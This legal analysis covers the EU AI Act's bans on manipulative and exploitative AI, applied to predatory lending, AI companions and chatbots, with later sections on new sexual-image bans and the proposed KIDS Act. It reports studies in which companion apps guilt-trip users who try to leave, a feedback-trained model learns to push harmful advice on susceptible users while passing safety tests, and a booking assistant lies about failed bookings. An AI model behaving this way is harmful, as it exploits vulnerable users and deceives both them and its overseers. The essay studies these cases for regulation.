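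The least clear ground is a "specific social or economic situation". Recital 29 mentions people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities. The Commission says temporary circumstances such as unemployment, heavy debt or migration status may also count. It excludes loneliness and grievances because anyone can experience them, but a system that exploits them may still breach point (a).

The Commission says point (b) omits the condition about informed decisions because the protected vulnerabilities already reduce people's ability to make them. That is convincing for a young child or someone with dementia, but not for a deaf accountant or an engineer who has just lost her job. A better explanation is that desperate people can understand an offer and still be unable to resist it.

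*The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) objects that the Act frames disability narrowly as a vulnerability while leaving much of accessibility to voluntary codes of conduct. Point (b) does not require accessibility. In the Commission's view, an app that disabled people cannot use does not exploit their vulnerabilities, because it does not target them.

Some practices fit both point (a) and point (b), in which case the Commission looks for the dominant aspect. Point (a) applies if the technique would work regardless of the person's specific vulnerability, and point (b) applies if the system targets a protected group or aims to exploit its vulnerabilities. Flashing images to sell products belongs under point (a), whereas targeting insurance offers at older people with reduced cognitive capacity belongs under point (b). However, Article 5 does not make the two points mutually exclusive.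 An authority would often prefer point (b) where it is available, because that point does not require proof of a manipulative technique or an impaired decision.

### Criticism of the closed list

*Human vulnerability in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Oxford University Press, 2024) lists people whom point (b) leaves out: victims of gender-based violence, employees, patients without disabilities, gamblers and people with other addictions. It contrasts the ban with Article 7, which lists the factors the Commission must consider when adding to the list of high-risk systems. These include imbalances of power and vulnerability due to status, authority or knowledge. An employee whose boss uses a manipulative system easily fits that description but is not covered by point (b).

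The boundary between points (a) and (b) can be arbitrary, as in the case of a chatbot for people recovering from a stroke. *Reaching the last mile* (Marsfeldt, Kasl et al., 2026) gives the message "If you skip exercises, you are failing your family" as an example of manipulation. A patient with lasting impairments counts as disabled, so point (b) could apply if the pressure led to significant harm. A patient who has recovered physically but is still frightened would have to rely on point (a), although the message may affect both patients in the same way.

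Some scholars object to labelling any group as vulnerable. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) draws on research ethics, where critics have found that such labels restrict people who do not need protection and miss others who do. It instead treats vulnerability as a relation between a person, a situation and a form of exposure. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), a toolkit for assessing large online platforms, similarly defines vulnerability as a heightened risk to fundamental rights that arises from dependence on a more powerful party.

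Galli and Novelli go further in *The Many Meanings of Vulnerability in the AI Act* (2024), arguing that all interaction with AI makes people vulnerable to some degree, depending on factors such as the system's purpose, its autonomy and how human it seems. They suggest that courts could treat the interaction itself as a "specific social situation". This would close most of the gaps, but it would also make the word "specific" meaningless, because every user would be in that situation. The Commission's later exclusion of loneliness strongly supports a narrower reading.

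The critics are right that the list doesn't match the ways people are actually vulnerable. But a relational definition is better suited to assessing risks than to imposing heavy fines. An Oxford University Press publication acknowledges that a ban needs a clear and foreseeable list, and argues that "social or economic situation" is neither clear nor foreseeable. Legislators could reduce the mismatch by adding named grounds, such as addiction or employment, to the list.

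### Loans, credit scores and phone brands

The Commission gives the example of an algorithm that targets advertisements for predatory financial products at people in low-income postcodes who are in a dire financial situation. A lender that runs such a system is a deployer, so it is using an AI system within the meaning of Article 5. The people it targets are in a specific economic situation, and the system exploits this by reaching them when despair makes them receptive. It does so even though it uses postcodes instead of bank balances, because postcodes can closely track poverty.

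The authority must then show that the advertisements have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour, for instance by leading people to take out loans they would otherwise have avoided. It need not show that anyone was misinformed, so stating the interest rate clearly would not be a defence. The loans must also be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Debt that grows for years and costs people their savings would probably qualify, because it lasts so long and the borrowers are vulnerable. If the loans were cheap and affordable, the same targeting would be lawful under point (b).

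A credit model may reject too many poor applicants because its training data were biased. Galli and Novelli ask whether "exploit" requires a system to use information about someone's vulnerability, or whether harming vulnerable people is enough. The Commission doesn't automatically treat accidental bias as exploitation, but it does if the company knows that its system unlawfully discriminates and is likely to cause significant harm, and does nothing to correct it.

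This extension is doubtful. Ignoring a known bias may be as blameworthy as creating it, but point (b) also requires distorted behaviour, and a model that rejects applicants does not usually change their behaviour. The same objection applies to the Commission's example of insurers that use AI to charge poorer customers more. Discrimination law and financial regulation are better suited to both cases.

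A shop that sets prices by the brand of a customer's phone is less likely to fall under the ban. The Commission excludes systems that target people by variables such as their phone, the size of their city or how often they travel, because these may reflect income in general but don't identify people in a specific vulnerable situation. That is reasonable for one variable, but a model that combines dozens of them might identify people in financial trouble more accurately than a postcode does. Exempting such a model because no single variable identifies these people would make little sense.

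### Laws without a threshold of significant harm

Much manipulation that does not meet the ban's thresholds is already illegal. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to change a consumer's decision, however small the loss. It would cover the false claim about the last hotel room, and probably the system that takes EUR 5 from a million people. But it protects only consumers dealing with traders.

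The GDPR applies whenever a system processes personal data, as almost all tailored manipulation does. It requires the processing to be fair, and according to the Future of Privacy Forum, Europe's data protection authorities regard manipulative interface designs, or "dark patterns", as a breach of that requirement. The Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from deceiving or manipulating users through their interface design, but only where the GDPR and the consumer directive do not already apply. Many chatbots are not covered by the Act because they are not online platforms.

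A single practice can violate several of these laws as well as the AI Act. Authorities will often find the older laws easier to enforce, since proving that a shopping assistant misled its customers takes much less evidence than proving that it seriously harmed them.

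## How the ban applies to chatbots and AI companions

AI companions are chatbots designed to act as friends, partners or confidants. Most of the companies that make them earn money from subscriptions, advertising or in-app purchases, so they profit when users keep talking. This gives the companies a reason to put emotional pressure on users, and researchers have tested how common that pressure is and whether it works.

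### What the experiments found

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They held 200 conversations with each app. A language model, GPT-4o, played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then announced that it was leaving. The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics:

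- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon
- hinting at something the user will miss
- implying that leaving will hurt the companion
- pressing the user to answer a question
- ignoring the goodbye
- describing physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm

Five of the apps used at least one of these tactics in an average of 37.4% of their replies, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app named Flourish, used none of them. These were short conversations with a simulated user, so the rates may differ for people who have used an app for months.

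In an experiment to test whether the tactics work, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion replied with either a polite farewell or one of five of the tactics, chosen at random, and people could then leave or keep chatting. They stayed for an average of 16 seconds after the polite farewell and 42 seconds after a guilt appeal ("I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!"). The most effective tactic, a hint that the companion had one more thing to say, kept them for 98 seconds. Questionnaires suggested that people stayed out of curiosity or anger. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect, though guilt may need a longer relationship to develop.

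A chatbot can learn to send such messages without the company writing them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist, and some users rated it higher if it encouraged harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them and encourage the behaviour, while giving everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not detect the change. The susceptible simulated users were easy to spot because their profiles usually described them as gullible or overdependent, but the result also held without those descriptions.

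*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the best recent measurement with real people. It tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Some discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with the model, which had secret instructions to favour one option, and a comparison group read slanted information cards. When the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to guilt or fear, 30.3% of its replies about policy contained one. When they gave it only the secret goal and an instruction not to deceive, 8.8% did. Neither figure shows how often the model manipulates people in ordinary use, when it has no secret goal.

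On policy, both versions of the model influenced people more than the cards did, but the more manipulative version was not significantly more effective than the other. This matters because point (a) requires both a manipulative technique and a distortion that results from it, and records of a chatbot's manipulative messages prove only the technique.

### A companion that plays on guilt

Suppose a companion app sends the guilt appeal from the experiment whenever a user says goodbye. The app is available in the EU, which satisfies the first condition of point (a).

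The second condition, a prohibited technique, is also fairly easy to prove. The message puts pressure on users instead of giving them a reason to stay, though it is not subliminal, since they read it. It is also deceptive, because an app with thousands of users does not exist solely for one of them. The provider could argue that the model learned this by itself, so the manipulation was not "purposeful", but a technique can be deceptive even if nobody intended to deceive. Some users will not believe the message (one participant in the experiment joked that the companion would now stop existing), but other participants tried to reassure the companion.

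Material distortion is harder to show. The experiment is good evidence that the message changes behaviour, because its recipients were chosen at random. But 26 extra seconds is hardly a substantial effect. The case would be much stronger if the company's data showed that such messages kept people up for an extra hour each night. An authority could also rely on the company's objective, for example if internal documents showed that it had tuned its farewells to make users stay for hours.

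The message must also appreciably impair users' ability to make an informed decision. De Freitas and colleagues examined 250 conversations in which people kept chatting after a manipulative farewell, and found that 75% of these users repeated that they wanted to leave. They knew their options and what they wanted. A guilt appeal mostly makes leaving unpleasant rather than misinforming the user. The condition fits better if the user believes that the companion needs them. It also fits the companion's hint that it has one more thing to say, because users stay for information that may not exist.

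The case is weakest on significant harm. The experiments measured longer chats, annoyance and users' intention to quit the app, none of which is a serious injury to health or finances. Companions may also help some people. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) cites many studies that link attachment to companions with lower well-being, but also some in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. Experiments can't settle the matter because, as Akbulut and colleagues note, causing participants real harm would be unethical. An authority would therefore need evidence from actual use, such as medical records, complaints or the provider's data on users who talk to the app all night. Financial harm is also possible. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reports that companion platforms are finding ways to charge for interaction, for example by limiting dialogue.

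The guilt appeal alone therefore probably does not breach point (a). A breach becomes likely if the provider learns that some users have become seriously dependent or suicidal and continues to send them such messages. Showing that most users are fine would not help the provider much. Williams and colleagues showed that a model can treat 98% of users well and still harm the rest, and the European Commission allows authorities to assess the effect on specific individuals when manipulation is personalised.

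### The same companion with a child or a lonely adult

If the user is 13, point (b) is much easier to apply, because the authority only has to show that the app exploits the child's age, materially distorts the child's behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

The European Commission considers children especially likely to become attached to AI systems. It gives the example of a system that simulates human emotions in conversations with children, fosters unhealthy attachment, manipulates how long they use it and distorts their understanding of human relationships. The Commission also recommends precaution when the risk to children is uncertain.

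Two difficulties remain. The research provides little evidence about children, since De Freitas and colleagues studied adults and Singh and colleagues deliberately left minors out of their simulations. The provider could also argue that it isn't exploiting anyone's age because it sends everyone the same message. This argument has some support from the Commission, which in overlapping cases prefers point (a) when a practice works regardless of the person's specific vulnerability. But it would be perverse if a company could avoid the stricter protection for children by manipulating adults as well. Article 5 does not require that result, and a company that knows many of its users are children is objectively making use of their age.

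Point (b) does not protect a lonely 40-year-old, because loneliness is not one of its grounds. The same person might qualify if they also had long-term depression that amounted to a disability, but the vulnerability that the app exploits would have to result from that disability. The European Commission mentions that systems may exploit older people's isolation to make manipulation more effective. An 80-year-old's loneliness could therefore support a case under point (b), but a lonely 40-year-old affected in the same way would have to rely on point (a), whose conditions are harder to meet.

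### The Commission's two companion examples

The Guidelines give one example of an AI companion that is likely to be illegal and one that is lawful. The first imitates human speech, behaviour and emotions and uses emotional cues to influence users. It makes them emotionally dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may lead to significant harm, such as suicidal behaviour. The second is also human-like and uses affective computing (technology that detects or simulates emotions) to be more appealing. It increases users' engagement but is not reasonably likely to cause them serious harm or "unhealthy attachment and dependency".

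The two products could look identical at launch, since both seem human and use emotion to keep people's attention. They differ mainly in their effects on users, which a provider may discover only after months. The guilt-tripping companion falls between these examples, because it uses a manipulative tactic that the lawful companion avoids, but it may not cause the harm that the illegal one does.

It is also unclear whether dependency itself counts as significant harm. In the first example, dependency leads to harm, but in the second, the European Commission lists it alongside serious harms, as if it were one of them. If dependency is enough, an authority could act against a companion before anyone has hurt themselves. The first reading fits Article 5 better, since people depend on many things without serious harm. Severe dependency that makes someone lose sleep, their job or their friends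 should qualify on either reading.

### What providers of chatbots must do

The ban also covers general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, even though their makers do not market them as companions. The European Commission expects providers to take "effective and verifiable" measures against manipulation before release, as far as these are feasible and proportionate. Its examples are safe design, technical safeguards and restrictions on use. Providers should also prohibit manipulative uses in their contracts with deployers, who must not bypass the safeguards.

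For some other bans in Article 5, the Commission accepts that a provider may only be able to give instructions and restrict use. For example, Article 5 bans emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions except for medical or safety reasons, and a provider may not know where a customer uses its system or whether the exception applies. The Commission does not make this allowance for the bans on manipulation and exploitation in points (a) and (b). A provider can test whether its own chatbot manipulates people, so a clause in the terms of use is unlikely to be enough. If an app lets users create characters, the provider would be unlikely to escape responsibility for a guilt-tripping character by blaming the user who wrote it, because such characters are easy to foresee.

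Testing has to cover long conversations. Singh and colleagues simulated 800 conversations of up to 12 turns with eight models. In some, the user gradually treated the chatbot more like a person, expressed more affection and became more dependent. Six models encouraged attachment significantly more in these conversations than in ordinary ones. Models from the same company behaved similarly, which suggests that training choices matter more than model size and that providers could reduce the problem. But the two AI systems that scored the conversations gave opposite results in 10 of 24 comparisons, so a provider should not rely on a single automated score.

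The obvious remedies may also fall short. Williams and colleagues found that adding ordinary safety training improved their models' results on safety tests but did not make them much less harmful. When they filtered bad conversations out of the training data, a booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but began talking users out of booking. Deployers can also influence a model's behaviour. Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *CogManip* that the instructions given to DeepSeek-V3.2 strongly affected which manipulative tactics it used on simulated users.

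Separately, makers of the most capable models must manage "harmful manipulation" as a systemic risk, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine model providers up to 3% of turnover or EUR 15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, no complaint, investigation, decision or fine under point (a) or (b) appears to have become public. Authorities do not have to announce every complaint, so some cases may be pending.

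Regulators have instead used other laws. Italy imposed a EUR 5 million fine over the companion app Replika under the GDPR, according to *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026). *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the EU designated ChatGPT for stricter supervision under the Digital Services Act, the first such designation of an AI chatbot, with a deadline of the end of November to comply. The Digital Services Act's own rule against manipulative design will apply to ChatGPT only if it counts as an online platform.

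According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office has opened an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, but it concerns AI agents that hacked other companies. Lawyers already dispute whether the Act covers that conduct.

If a company builds a chatbot on its own model, as OpenAI and Google do, the AI Office would probably lead any case. The original Act already let it supervise such systems, and the 2026 amendment enlarged its role. National authorities would normally handle a companion app that runs on another company's model. The procedure for the AI Office's fines is still in draft. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a five-year limitation period that investigative steps could restart, up to a maximum of ten years. A long period would suit companion cases because harm may take years to emerge.

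### The new bans on sexual images

The 2026 amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, added two bans on sexual material to Article 5. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Point (bb) covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material.

According to the test quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), a provider breaks the law if its system is intended to produce such material. It also breaks the law if the system lacks adequate safeguards and such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of its design, without significant technical modification. For example, the provider of an image generator that undresses a photographed person whenever a user types a simple request would break the law if the generator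 had no effective filter. A single such image that nobody could produce again would not be enough. A deployer violates the bans only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

These bans fill a gap. Points (a) and (b) cover only AI practices that distort people's behaviour, but someone whose face appears in a fake nude image has not necessarily done or decided anything. The European Commission had listed the generation of child sexual abuse material as an example of harm under point (b), but that reading was strained for the same reason.

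The test could also affect how courts interpret the older bans in points (a) and (b) of Article 5, whose legal definitions, unlike the test, don't include a provider's safeguards. A court might conclude that legislators would have included a defence based on precautions in the older bans if they had wanted one, so providers have no such defence there. Or it might treat the new wording as support for the Commission, which already considers precautions under those bans. The first argument is closer to the text, but the second is more practical for chatbots, whose providers can't prevent every manipulative reply.

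A similar test would make it much easier to prosecute a companion app that guilt-trips users when they say goodbye, because nobody would have to prove harm. If an app answers more than half of all goodbyes with emotional pressure, the pressure is both foreseeable and reproducible.

### The KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act

The Commission proposed something similar for children on 17 September 2026. Under Article 14 of its KIDS Act, providers of AI companions and general chatbots that minors can access would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). By default, chatbots could not reuse what a minor had told them in earlier conversations, except for safety. Providers would have to assess the risks before release and, unless they are very small companies,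 monitor them afterwards. Social networks and games could not automatically switch on a companion for minors or encourage them to use it.

The proposal does not require significant harm, so the guilt appeal would probably violate it if the app were open to children. But Roeingh points out that the proposal does not clearly distinguish dependency from ordinary attachment. A child may find comfort in a chatbot without relying on it, and the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. The proposal also does not expressly cover how companies train their models, although training on users' approval can produce this behaviour.

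Roeingh sees the KIDS Act as filling a gap, because lawmakers did not have relationships with chatbots in mind when they wrote the AI Act. The proposal's lower threshold supports this view, since there would be less need for a new law if point (b) already covered every companion that makes children dependent. Another reading is that the KIDS Act makes an existing general rule more specific. The Commission had already described a companion that fosters unhealthy attachment in children as a possible breach of point (b), and detailed design rules are easier to follow and enforce than a ban that depends on proving harm.

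For children, both readings are partly right. Point (b) already covers the most harmful companions, and the KIDS Act would let authorities act earlier and against milder cases. The proposal does not imply that companions fall outside Article 5, since one practice can breach several laws.

The KIDS Act would not help lonely adults. They might benefit more from the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law on practices such as dark patterns and addictive design. The Commission had scheduled the proposal for late 2026. Like the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the law could regulate manipulative farewells without requiring significant harm.
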